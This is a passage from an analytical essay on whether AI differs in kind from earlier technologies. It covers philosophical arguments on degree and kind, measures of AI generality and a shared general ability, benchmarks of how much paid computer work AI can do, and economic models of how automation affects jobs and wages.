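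Applied to the device, the forward version would show that AI that does everything is only another calculator, and the backward version would show that the calculator was already as great a break with the past as such AI. These conclusions can't both be right, and both versions use the same reasoning, so neither gives anyone a reason to believe its conclusion.

Most philosophers who study the heap paradox agree that the argument is faulty, but they disagree about where the fault lies. Some believe that words like "heap" have exact boundaries that nobody can discover, so one step of the argument is false but nobody can know which. Others believe that there is a range of borderline cases, and that people could reasonably draw the line at any of several places within it. A million grains make a heap wherever they draw it. On both theories, there are still clear cases at each end, such as a device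 that does one task and a device that does all of them.

Adler (1966), in *Mortimer Adler lectures; The difference it makes, part 1*, argued that if human beings differ from other animals only in degree, nobody can draw a sharp line between persons and things, and the distinction becomes meaningless. He feared that people who thought themselves superior could then justify treating others as animals. The fear was serious, but the lack of a sharp line does not make a distinction meaningless. Nobody can name the day on which a particular child becomes an adult, yet there is a real difference between a child of four and a woman of forty. Legislators deal with the cases in between by choosing an age such as eighteen, which is somewhat arbitrary but not absurd, as four would be.

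The paradox also has a practical form. The philosopher Dorothy Edgington describes a dieter who doesn't care about the difference one chocolate will make, and an unwelcome job that could always wait until tomorrow. AI companies release new models every few weeks, most of them only somewhat better than the last, so it can always seem that this particular release is no reason to change the rules. Someone who reasons this way every time will never change them. But gradual progress also doesn't show that AI has already crossed an important line. People have to check that by looking at what current systems can do.

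### A working test

Bartha's theory of analogy suggests that a difference is one of kind, for a given conclusion, when the reason the conclusion held before no longer applies. This test requires neither a radical difference nor a sharp line. Ice and water differ in kind for the conclusion that the lake will bear a person's weight, because the rigid surface has gone, but not for the conclusion that the lake contains hydrogen. The injured workman's crane differed in kind from the bottle of ginger beer because he could inspect the crane. The lift did not differ in kind from the bottle, even though the two have almost nothing else in common.

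The test makes evidence relevant to what would otherwise be an argument about labels. Anyone who says society will adapt to AI has to explain why it adapted to earlier machines, and others can then check whether that explanation also applies to AI. A reason may also weaken gradually, as it does for workers in the series of devices, so the test allows for cases where AI differs in kind only partly, or where it is unclear whether it does.

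It is harder to tell whether a difference is one of kind when a conclusion about older tools rests on more than one reason. For example, a carpenter controls a drill because they choose where each hole goes and can stop the drill by releasing the trigger. The user of an AI agent with a reliable off switch would lose the first kind of control but keep the second. Whether the user is still in control then depends on whether being able to stop the agent is enough, which depends on how much it can do before anyone notices a problem.

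Even if the reason people adapted to calculators doesn't apply to AI that does everything, they might still adapt to it, for example because governments share out the income it produces. But calculators would then no longer be evidence for or against people adapting to such AI.

One objection is that this makes "kind" depend on what people care about. An engineer who plans the electricity supply may regard an AI data centre as one more large customer, while a translator regards the same machines as the end of a career. If both are right, perhaps there is no fact about whether AI differs in kind. Khalidi (2023), in *Natural Kinds*, describes a similar worry about scientific categories and illustrates it with beef, which American and British butchers cut differently. Neither way of dividing a cow is the only correct one. Adler would have objected more strongly, because he thought that people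 who justify their conduct by the results they like can justify the opposite conduct just as easily.

Khalidi replies that a classification can serve somebody's interests and still be accurate, because an interest in how the world divides up can lead people to real divisions. He is defending scientists, who want to understand the world, whereas most people who argue about AI have practical interests such as their jobs or their safety. But his reply still works if interests only affect which question people ask. Suppose a bridge can carry ten tonnes. A nine-tonne lorry and an eleven-tonne lorry differ in kind for a driver about to cross it, but not for a clerk recording their number plates. The driver has a reason to ask about weight that the clerk lacks, but what the driver wants has no effect on whether the bridge collapses. This also answers Adler, because once people have settled on a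 conclusion and the reason for it, they can't get opposite answers from the same facts.

People can still choose a question that gives the answer they want. Someone who wants AI to seem ordinary can ask whether customers will learn to use it, and someone who wants it to seem unprecedented can ask whether any earlier machine wrote novels. The best protection is to state what conclusion the comparison is meant to support before making it. Altman's point that mathematics teaching survived the calculator is good evidence that teachers can change what they teach. It is much weaker evidence for Andreessen's view that there will always be new work for people, because a school can change its syllabus even if no one later pays its pupils for what they learned.

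## Generality: one system for many kinds of work

Workers who lost a task to the calculator or the table saw could turn to other work, partly because neither machine could do much else. Generality is how many kinds of task one system can do without being rebuilt. A chatbot that translates letters, drafts contracts and writes programs is far more general than a table saw. But people called electricity and the computer general long before chatbots existed, and society adapted to both.

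### Electricity reaches every industry, one machine at a time

Economists use a similar phrase for something else. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies*, which appeared as a journal article in 1995, gave the term "general-purpose technology" three criteria:

- Many industries use the technology as an input.
- It has the potential to keep improving.
- Improvements in it make it more profitable for the industries that use it to invent things of their own, and their inventions in turn make it more profitable to improve the technology.

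The electric motor meets all three. Electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the horsepower installed in American manufacturing in 1900 and more than 80 per cent by 1930. Cheaper power was only part of the gain. A steam engine drove a factory's machines through belts and shafts, so the machines had to stand close to it. Once each machine had its own small motor, owners could arrange the machines in whatever order suited the work, and many redesigned their factories.

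Yet no single electric machine was general. The same current runs a sewing machine and a drill, but the drill cannot sew. Somebody had to invent each machine, and it wasn't obvious beforehand that jobs like sewing and polishing could be done with a turning shaft. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg argue that markets tend to produce such inventions "too little, too late". Motor makers and sewing machine makers depend on each other's progress, but neither earns the full benefit of its own, so both invest too little. This was bad for growth, but it also meant that electricity changed one trade after another over several decades, and that people had work designing the machines.

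A system can also be general without being a general-purpose technology. For example, a chatbot that could do fifty kinds of work but cost a million dollars an hour would change very little. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) make the same distinction in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, though they see growing support for the view that fully general AI would meet many of the economists' criteria for a general-purpose technology. So people who call AI a general-purpose technology like electricity may be right about how far it will spread, but it doesn't follow that each new use will require someone to build a new machine.

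### The computer was already general

The programmable computer is a better precedent because it is one machine for many kinds of work. Turing (1950) explained why with a toy example in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. A wheel clicks through three positions, moving once a second unless a lever holds it still, and a lamp lights in one of the positions. A short table can describe this machine by listing which position comes next for each position and lever setting. A computer that stores the table can work out everything the wheel will do. With a different table, the same computer can imitate a different machine.

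Turing called digital computers universal because one of them, with enough storage and speed, can imitate any machine that moves between a limited number of distinct states. Engineers therefore don't need to build a new machine for each kind of computation. Turing thought that even Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed in the nineteenth century and never finished, would have been universal.

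A serious objection to treating the generality of AI as new is that a language model is a program running on a digital computer, so it can't do anything that such computers couldn't already do in principle. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) take the danger of extinction seriously, but they also find it hard to defend the claim that AI is fundamentally unlike every earlier technology, because automated planning, learning from feedback and the copying of software all have long histories. They think attention should go to how broadly people can reuse what one system has learned, and how easily they can connect it to tools and organisations.

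The usual reply is that a computer needs a separate program for each task, while a language model accepts the task in ordinary words. Turing explained that to make a machine do a human computer's work, a programmer had to ask that person how they did it and then write out the method as instructions. Ada Lovelace had noted the same limit in 1843, writing that the Analytical Engine could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and he estimated that at that rate sixty people would need fifty years to write a program that could pass for a person in conversation. He suggested writing a simpler program, comparable to a child's mind, and teaching it. Developers of language models took a broadly similar route by writing a program that learns and then training it on text.

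The reply exaggerates the contrast. Most people who use computers have never written a program, because they can buy one somebody else wrote. Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that instructions or a few examples are enough for some uses of a language model, but others require further training, new data or a lot of engineering. They add that a task may be new to the user and still closely resemble something in the training text, in which case success is weaker evidence of generality than it seems.

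An accountant in 1990 could use a computer only for tasks that somebody could explain precisely enough to program and had thought worth programming. Much human work is hard to reduce to rules. Turing gave the example of a traffic light that shows red and green together. A rule to stop at red and go at green doesn't cover that case, and he agreed that nobody could write rules for every such case. Nobody gives a language model a complete set of rules either, but its training text describes people dealing with many odd situations, so it can often produce a sensible answer to a new one. When a task needs an ordinary program, the user can now ask a coding agent to write it.

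Whether this is a difference in kind depends on why society coped with computers. One possible reason is that people had to analyse and program each task separately, which took years and employed many of them. That reason is now much weaker. Another possible reason, which may still apply, is that firms are slow to reorganise around any new machine. Anyone who uses the objection to defend the comparison with calculators also has to accept that the computer, unlike the calculator, put a whole occupation out of work.

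### Five levels of generality

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose a scale of how general an AI agent is. It starts at G.0, for a system that can't perform a task in any domain, and has five higher levels. They apply the scale to four systems, none of them recent.

| Level | What the agent can do | Their examples |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | Master one specific task, with no transfer even to closely related ones | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go |
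| G.2 | Master a set of closely related tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Work successfully in several domains that need different mental abilities | ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| G.4 | Work successfully in most domains of human mental work | None |
| G.5 | Do every kind of human mental work | None |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel designed the scale partly to improve on a 2024 paper by Morris and co-authors, which grades AI systems by performance but divides them only into "narrow" and "general" by breadth. In that paper, a "competent" system matches the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. AlphaGo counts as a narrow virtuoso. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that generality also comes in degrees. A self-driving car and a Go program are both narrow, for example, but driving combines navigation,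 avoiding obstacles and obeying traffic law. Anyone trying to forecast a system's effects needs to know how narrow or general it is.

The five levels have their own weakness because they mix breadth with skill. The lower two require mastery, whereas G.3 requires only that the agent work successfully. AlphaGo plays Go far better than ChatGPT-3.5 does almost anything, yet it ranks two levels lower. That is reasonable for a measure of range, but a high level doesn't show how much work a system does better than people. The boundary between G.3 and G.4 also depends on how finely one divides mental work into domains. A model that drafts contracts well but argues cases badly has covered one of two domains if contracts and advocacy are separate, but if law is a single domain, whether the model has covered it is unclear.

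Generality is also separate from autonomy, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate on another scale. They consider Waymo's car more autonomous than ChatGPT-3.5, although the car does far fewer kinds of work. A pocket calculator would score low on both.

### One ability or many

A model that does well at mathematics usually does well at programming and science too. This could mean that a single general ability underlies all its skills. Psychologists have argued over whether people have such an ability since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others and proposed a common cause, which he called general intelligence, or g.

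David Krakauer, who contrasted the abacus with the calculator, looked for such a factor in language models in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). He collected the scores of 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Many scores were missing, so his main analysis covers the 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science.

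Krakauer used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models. Each test is first rescaled to have a variance of 1, so five tests have a total variance of 5. The best combination would capture about 1 of the 5 if the tests were unrelated, and all 5 if they were perfectly correlated. Krakauer's captured 4.5, or 90 per cent. The usual figure for human mental tests is between 40 and 60 per cent.

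Much of this could reflect progress, since newer models are better at nearly everything. Krakauer therefore estimated how fast scores on each benchmark rose over time, and analysed only how far each model stood above or below that trend. The general component still explained 77 per cent. He also compared models released within a few months of one another. The general component explained 92 per cent among models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77 per cent among those from April to September 2024. He attributes the fall to companies starting to specialise, after a period when they had all taken the same approach of making models larger.

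The evidence for this decline is weak. Each of the two periods contains only seven models. For the period after September 2024, when "reasoning" models arrived, Krakauer reports a further drop to 64 per cent on a set of four benchmarks, but that figure comes from four models, too few for a significance test. He found no statistically significant second factor in any group he could test.

After Krakauer removed the general component, the remaining correlations between tests were mostly negative, averaging −0.24, and he concludes that models gain some skills at the expense of others. But removing the component itself creates negative correlations. When all five tests have almost equal weight in it, as they did here, each model's five remainders must add up to roughly zero, so a positive remainder on one test requires a negative one on another. If the remainders vary about equally, their average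 correlation will be −1/4, very close to what he found. The individual correlations are more informative than the average. Competition mathematics was still positively correlated with advanced science, and school arithmetic with programming, which suggests two clusters of skills.

A larger sample gives more support for a single factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a factor analysis, a related method, of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. One factor explained 75 per cent of the variance, and the standard test for the number of factors gave no reason to add another. The paper concludes only that if the ten benchmarks all measure much the same thing, they may be missing other abilities.

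In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, Kearns (2026) suspects that the general factor is mostly a proxy for model size. Larger models do better on most tests, just as older children do better than younger ones, and that doesn't show that a single ability is responsible. An ordinary factor analysis of his data on 19 kinds of puzzle found one factor that accounted for 72 per cent of the variation the puzzles shared. He then built a statistical model that includes size as a cause of ability and assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve as ability rises, since no score can go above 100 per cent. In this model, the dominant factor split into three, accounting for 41, 36 and 14 per cent.

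But Kearns got almost the same result when he kept the S-shaped curve and left size out, with factors of 41, 37 and 14 per cent, so including size did not cause the split. Whether these models appear to have one main ability or several therefore depends heavily on how the analyst converts scores into ability. Individual benchmarks raise the same problem. MMLU, a widely used test, has 14,042 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and many people read its single score as a measure of general ability. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) found that the two groups designers had divided its questions into do not measure one interchangeable ability.

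These studies measure whether skills rise and fall together from one model to the next, not how many kinds of work one model can do, so they don't settle how general AI is. A group of models could be bad at every task and still show a perfect general factor. A model could also do a hundred kinds of work through a hundred unrelated skills, and an employer who wanted to replace the people doing that work would not care whether the skills were related. It matters more to people who test models for safety. If one ability underlies all the skills, testers can use a few good tests to predict how a model will do on tasks that nobody has tried. A model with several separate abilities may pass those tests and still fail at something they left out.

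### Safety testing without an intended use

Engineers who look for hazards in a product normally begin with its purpose. They consider who will use it, how they might misuse it, and what could then go wrong. This can work well. When drafting the proposed American rule for table saws, officials knew what the saws were for and how they injured people, so they could write one precise test for the hazard.

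The developer of a general model has no such starting point. The same model may help one person plan a holiday and another adjust the dose of a medicine. Sienicki and Sienicki note that developers may not anticipate every use. The hazards also change after release, because a new tool or instruction can alter what the model can do. Tests of a chatbot that only answers questions may be a poor guide to how the same model behaves once it can send emails. Nobody has a complete list of the behaviour that evaluators ought to examine.

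A power company doesn't know what its customers will plug in, just as the developer of a general model doesn't know what its users will ask for. But each appliance has a manufacturer that can test it for its intended use. With a general model, there may be no such company between the developer and the user. A user can invent a new use by typing a sentence, and nobody will have checked that use beforehand.

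One solution is to test a model together with its tools, stored information and permissions. A firm that uses a model only to answer questions about parcel deliveries has given it an intended use, so the firm can examine the hazards in the ordinary way and limit them. If the model can read the delivery database but can't change it, it can't delete an order, although it may still mislead a customer. This approach works well for products with a fixed purpose, but it is much harder to apply to a general assistant, because its selling point is that customers can ask it for anything.

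Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also expect generality to affect who should oversee AI. A specialised agent can be dangerous in its own field but is unlikely to cause trouble in several industries at once. A general one can carry risks from one system into another, or behave unexpectedly in a setting nobody anticipated. A regulator who knows only aviation or only medicine could miss such problems, which is one argument for having separate rules for general-purpose models.

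### One flaw in many places

Table saws injure people in separate accidents, but copies of one AI model can all fail for the same reason. Sienicki and Sienicki call this common-mode failure and distinguish it from a failure that spreads from one system to another, as when a power cut stops the trains.

Suppose ten hospitals check prescriptions with ten different programs, and each program fails on one day in a hundred, independently of the others. The chance that all ten fail on a given day is one in a hundred billion billion. If the hospitals all use the same model instead, and a shared flaw makes it fail everywhere on one day in a hundred, all ten fail together three or four times a year. Each hospital averages the same number of failures in both cases, but when the shared model fails, no nearby hospital is working normally and able to help.

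Ordinary software, like AI, can cause harm in many places at once, because every copy of an operating system has the same bugs. A general model's flaws can affect a wider range of work, because the same model may be doing unrelated jobs. A bug in a program for checking prescriptions affects only prescriptions, but a model that sometimes misreads tables of figures could get prescriptions, loan applications and building plans wrong in the same week. The people responsible for each might not realise that their problems had the same cause.

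One advantage of shared models is that a company running one on its own servers can correct it for every customer at once, whereas nobody could quickly refit ten million table saws. Customers can protect themselves from a model's mistakes by using models from different companies and by keeping staff who can do the work without AI. Asking a second copy of the same model to check the first is much less reliable, because it may make the same mistake.

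## Task coverage: what work is left for people

Task coverage is the share of human work tasks that a system does at least as well as people, at no greater cost. It differs from generality, because a system that can attempt almost any kind of work may still do most of it badly. Coverage matters more than generality to a worker who fears replacement, since an employer gains little from a machine that drafts contracts worse than the staff do. The claim that AI outperforms people at "most tasks" is about coverage, and whether it is true can depend on how the person making it weights the tasks.

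Suppose an office worker has ten tasks and AI does eight of them better. Those eight are mostly short and take 24 hours of a 40-hour week. The other two, visiting clients and settling complaints, take the remaining 16. AI covers 80 per cent of this worker's tasks by count but only 60 per cent by time. If the visits and complaints also bring in half of what the worker earns for the firm, AI covers 50 per cent by value, which is not most of the job. Coverage by count is usually the easiest figure to produce, but it can be badly misleading, and an employer who wants to know how many hours AI could save needs coverage by time.

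### Two tests built from paid work

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the company Scale AI built a test largely from work that freelancers had already done for clients. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes the test's 240 projects, which cover 23 of the 64 categories of work on the freelance marketplace Upwork. The projects include work in architecture, product design, audio production and data analysis. Each has a written brief, the files needed for the work, and the finished product a professional delivered. The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours and charged a median of $200.

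An AI agent receives the brief and files and must deliver the whole project. Three people then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the percentage of projects for which the agent's work is accepted.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5 per cent. Agents often delivered corrupt files or childlike drawings, and one video ran eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 41.3 per cent, a result Anthropic published with *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

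Better models explain only part of the rise. For the July test, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised its drafts. Employers could provide all of this too, so the improvement is still relevant to jobs.

The share of work an agent completes on the index also depends on whether projects are weighted by value. In 2025, Manus passed 2.5 per cent of the projects, but these made up 1.2 per cent of the total value ($1,720 of $143,991). Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 both passed 2.1 per cent, but Sonnet's projects were worth $1,280 and Grok's $858.

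The automation rate measures the quality of AI work but not its cost, and task coverage depends on both. In July each attempt by Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150. If every attempt had used the full amount, each success would have cost about $950, compared with an average human price of $633. The true figure was lower because many attempts stayed under the limit. But a client would also have to find out which attempts had succeeded. When the Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge, the judge accepted 17.9 per cent of the work by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, whereas human judges accepted 6.25 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was crude, which a judge could notice only by opening the model in the right software.

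AI agents were no less successful on projects that had taken professionals longer. They could finish in minutes some digital art or programming work that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. It is therefore hard to guess from a job's length or apparent difficulty whether AI can do it.

OpenAI's test, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), weights work differently, counting a small occupation as much as a large one. The researchers started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of American GDP. In each sector, they chose the occupations with the highest total earnings among those that consist mainly of computer work. The resulting 44 occupations earn a combined $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks from their own work, each taking about seven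 hours on average. For the main results, other professionals compared the answers to 220 of these tasks, five from each occupation, without being told which came from a person.

The best model in October 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9 per cent for its own GPT-5.2 that December.

The best AI scored nearly 48 per cent on GDPval and 2.5 per cent on the Remote Labor Index in the same month. GDPval's tasks mainly involve producing documents, spreadsheets and slides, and the instructions include all the information needed. In most jobs, finding out what the client wants is part of the work, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that scores dropped when they gave the models less context. The Remote Labor Index has far more design, video and 3D work, which was harder for AI. Both tests leave out physical work and anything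 that involves dealing with other people, such as tutoring or managing a team, so even a perfect score on both would not show that AI can do most human work.

The research organisation Epoch AI tested AI more directly by giving six models 11 tasks from its own employees' work, including designing graphics and drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best models met about 65 per cent of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A draft that meets two-thirds of the requirements may still need a lot of an employee's time. Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models, and Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of staff.

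In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) choose not to represent the whole economy. They expect AI to earn its first trillion dollars in a few fields where very capable models are most valuable, such as chip design and finance, so their benchmark covers those fields and leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scores 12 per cent on it. This design is sensible for an investor, but an insurance clerk could learn little from the results about their own work.

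By these measures, AI at the end of 2026 matches professionals on a large and fast-growing share of computer work, but nobody has shown that it does so for most human work. How rising coverage affects workers is an economic question.

### How workers have usually recovered

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, uses farming to illustrate how automation usually proceeds. Better ploughs first made farmers more productive at part of their job, and their wages rose. Then machines such as the seed drill and the thresher took over whole tasks, and farmers spent their time on what was left. Eventually combine harvesters and tractors did nearly everything, and farm employment collapsed. About 90 per cent of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago, and now only a few per cent do. Workers moved to factories and later to offices.

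Automating part of a job can help the person who does it by raising their output per hour. Suppose a bookkeeper needs one hour for each set of accounts, and a machine takes over a share *s* of that work at negligible cost. The bookkeeper then spends 1 − *s* hours on each set and finishes 1/(1 − *s*) sets an hour.

| Share of the job machines do | Output per worker compared with before |
|---|---|
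| 50% | 2 times |
| 60% | 2.5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |
| 100% | No worker needed |

The share of work that AI covers has to be measured in time. AI can do eight of the office worker's ten tasks, but those eight take up only 60 per cent of the hours, so output could rise to 2.5 times its current level. Someone who used 80 per cent, the share of tasks, would wrongly expect output to rise to five times its current level.

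When output per worker rises, jobs survive only if customers buy more. After machines take over 90 per cent of the work, ten bookkeepers can produce what a hundred used to. For all hundred to keep their jobs, customers must buy ten times as many accounts. If the price also falls by 90 per cent, customers must spend at least as much on accounts in total as they did before. The economist William Stanley Jevons observed a similar effect in the nineteenth century, when more efficient steam engines led people to burn more coal. But nobody eats ten times as much when food becomes cheap, which is one reason many farm jobs disappeared.

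Amodei used this argument himself in May 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, quotes him saying that if AI automates 90 per cent of a job, the remaining 10 per cent expands to fill people's time and makes them about ten times as productive. Amodei also mentioned Amdahl's law, the computer science rule that the slowest part of a system limits its speed. The formula above is a case of this law. For example, if a machine does 99 per cent of the accounts but the bookkeeper has to spend 9 per cent of the original hour checking them, the checking and the remaining 1 per cent still take a tenth of an hour per set, so output rises 10 times instead of 100.

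When the share of a job's tasks that AI can do rises from 90 to 99 per cent, the worker becomes ten times more productive, but once it reaches 100, the employer no longer needs the worker. A profession's productivity and pay could therefore keep rising until shortly before its jobs disappear, so rising pay at 90 per cent is weak evidence about what will happen at 100.

### Why Amodei expects AI to be different

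The farmers recovered because other work was available. In his January essay, Amodei bets "pretty strongly" against the same thing happening with AI, for four reasons.

One is speed. He writes that in two years models went from barely completing a line of code to writing nearly all the code for some engineers. People need longer than that to retrain. He accepts that speed alone would make the change more painful but would not prevent an eventual recovery.

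His second reason is cognitive breadth. Junior jobs in finance, consulting and law require similar abilities, so if a machine took over one field, graduates could move to the other two. But AI may disrupt all three at once, and it may also be good at the new jobs that would normally replace the old ones. Mazeika and colleagues likewise argue that a system with general mental skills, unlike a calculator, could do the new jobs that workers move to.

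Third, AI seems to improve from the bottom of the ability range upwards. Amodei says that Anthropic's models progressed from mediocre to strong to very strong programmers. He fears that AI will displace people of lower intellectual ability across many professions, and that retraining won't help them because ability is harder to change than skills. This is the most speculative of his reasons. AI has not improved evenly, as the music transcription example shows, and the best model on a test may still make mistakes that no junior employee would.

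The fourth is that AI companies can fill the gaps in what their products do. If a machine makes widgets but people still have to load the raw material, which takes 1 per cent of the original effort, the same workers can turn out 100 times as many widgets, but their jobs depend on the machine being unable to load itself. AI companies look for these gaps, collect examples of the tasks their models fail, and train the next model on them. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent in about thirteen months, which is some evidence for this. But companies can most easily fix weaknesses that show up quickly in a test. It is harder to collect examples of work whose quality becomes clear only after years, such as training an apprentice.

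AI's breadth and its ability to fill gaps are the two features that would make it different in kind from earlier tools when it comes to whether displaced workers find other jobs. The farmers could move to work that the new machines couldn't do, and these two features remove that supply of work. How quickly AI displaces people, and in what order, affects how bad the transition is and who suffers most.

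Amodei thinks slow adoption of AI will only delay its effects on jobs. He grants that people could move into physical work, but says machines already do much of it and AI could speed up the development of robots. He is less sure about jobs that need a human touch, but doubts they can provide work for nearly everyone.

### The comparative-advantage reply

Many economists would object that people can find paid work even if AI is better at everything, because people would still have a comparative advantage in some tasks. Someone has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less than others by spending time on it. In *Import AI 464*, Clark (2026) framed the July results of the Remote Labor Index as a contest between AI's growing capability and people's growing comparative advantage.

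Suppose people and AI systems can each write reports or carry out repairs, and can do the following amounts in an hour.

| | Reports | or repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 2 |
| AI | 100 | 20 |

Suppose an AI can write 100 reports or do 20 repairs in an hour, while a person can write one report or do two repairs. The AI is better at both, but if its time is scarce, everyone gains when it writes and the person repairs. In the time each needs for a repair, the AI could write five reports and the person half of one. If reports sell for $1, each repair the AI does means forgoing $5 of reports. A person can charge up to that price and earn up to $10 an hour from repairs, compared with $1 from reports.

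This result depends on AI time being scarce. Companies can build more data centres and make models cheaper to run, and Anthropic charged less for Fable 5.2 than for the model it replaced. If an hour of AI time falls to $2, an AI repair costs 10 cents. The person still has a comparative advantage in repairs, but earns at most 20 cents an hour.

If AI cut the price of a report from $1 to 2 cents and a person's pay from $10 an hour to 20 cents, an hour's pay would still buy ten reports. But anything AI didn't make cheaper would take much more work to afford. A $5 meal would take 25 hours to earn instead of half an hour. Land could become even less affordable, because nobody can make more of it and AI companies may want it too. So even though comparative advantage guarantees that trade is worthwhile, a person may not earn enough from it to live on.

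The trade may not happen at all. Amodei argues that if AI is thousands of times more productive than people, even tiny transaction costs could make people not worth employing. In the example, a person's hour of repairs saves the AI six minutes. If the AI takes seven minutes to explain the job and check the result, it loses a minute by hiring the person, even at a wage of zero. If the AI could do 2,000 repairs an hour, the person's hour of work would save it less than four seconds.

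### Horses, and why people are not horses

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief warned that human labour might lose its importance, as horses did on farms after the tractor arrived. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1915 and only about three million by 1960. Horses probably had a comparative advantage in something throughout this decline. But once tractors were cheap, most of the work a horse could do was worth less than the cost of its feed and stabling, just as a wage of 20 cents an hour wouldn't cover a person's food and rent.

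Leontief's comparison of workers to horses works better as a warning about wages than as a prediction of poverty. Horses provided little besides muscle power and couldn't learn new work. Unlike horses, people can also own shares in AI companies or vote to tax them, although they may find it harder to insist on part of the gains once nobody needs their labour.

The economist David Autor argued in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015) that most jobs combine many tasks that depend on one another, so when a machine does some of them, the rest become more valuable. His best-known example is the cash machine. It reduced the number of tellers each American bank branch needed, which made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. The number of tellers rose from about 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010, and they spent more of their time advising customers and selling services.

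Lichtenberg points out that teller jobs eventually fell sharply as banking moved away from branches. A machine may complement workers at first and later help replace them. Autor was also confident because much human work is hard to reduce to rules, but that matters less now that language models learn from examples. His main argument still applies as long as people do at least one essential part of a job better than AI.

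### What the economists' models assume

Several economists have modelled the disagreement mathematically, which makes it easier to see what each conclusion depends on. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed the most influential approach in papers such as *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). They treat production as a list of tasks, some done by people and others by machines. Automation moves tasks from people to machines, which reduces workers' share of income. It also makes the economy more productive, which raises the demand for labour in the remaining tasks. Businesses also invent new tasks in which people have an advantage.

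A simplified example shows how these effects compete. Suppose an economy produces 100 units and people do 60 per cent of the tasks, weighted by value, so workers receive 60 units. Automation then reduces their share to 50 per cent. Workers are better off if output rises to 130, which gives them 65 units, but worse off if it rises only to 110, which gives them 55. Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so technologies" for machines that have the second result, because they are just good enough to replace people but add little to output. New tasks could bring the workers' share back up to 60 per cent.

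"Automation and New Tasks" (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) estimates that between 1947 and 1987, automation reduced demand for labour in the United States by about half a per cent a year, and new tasks raised it by almost exactly as much. From 1987 to 2017, automation reduced demand by about 0.7 per cent a year and new tasks raised it by about half that. This offset, which people cite as a law of economics, had therefore weakened well before language models. It also depends on people being better than machines at the new tasks, which Amodei doubts.

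*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models what happens to wages as machines steadily take on more complex tasks. If there is no limit to the complexity of the tasks people can do, and there are always enough highly complex ones, people always have work and wages can rise forever. If there is a limit, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse. Wages may also fall earlier, if automation pushes workers into the remaining tasks faster than the economy builds the equipment and buildings that make their labour valuable. Human brains are finite, which is a reason to expect a limit, but we can't infer from this how soon machines will reach it.

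Restrepo went further in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), which assumes that AI can do all economically valuable work, given enough computing power. He separates "bottleneck" work, which the economy needs in order to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which it can grow without. As computing power expands, machines take over all the bottleneck work, though people may keep some of the supplementary work. Wages then approach the cost of the computing power that would replace a worker, which is how the repairer's pay fell to 20 cents. That cost could be high or low, and so could wages. But workers' share of total income approaches zero, because output grows with computing power and would barely fall if people stopped working.

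All these models allow for a long period in which automation raises wages. They differ mainly on what people will still be better at afterwards. That depends on AI's future abilities, which economic theory can't predict, but labour market data can show how far automation has gone.

### The job market in 2026

Some of the best evidence against a crisis so far comes from Anthropic, whose chief executive has warned of one. In July its head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that he saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarises his reasons. Unemployment was 4.2 per cent in June, and it had not risen faster among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude than among other workers. Claude also didn't handle all the tasks of any occupation in the US Labor Department's database.

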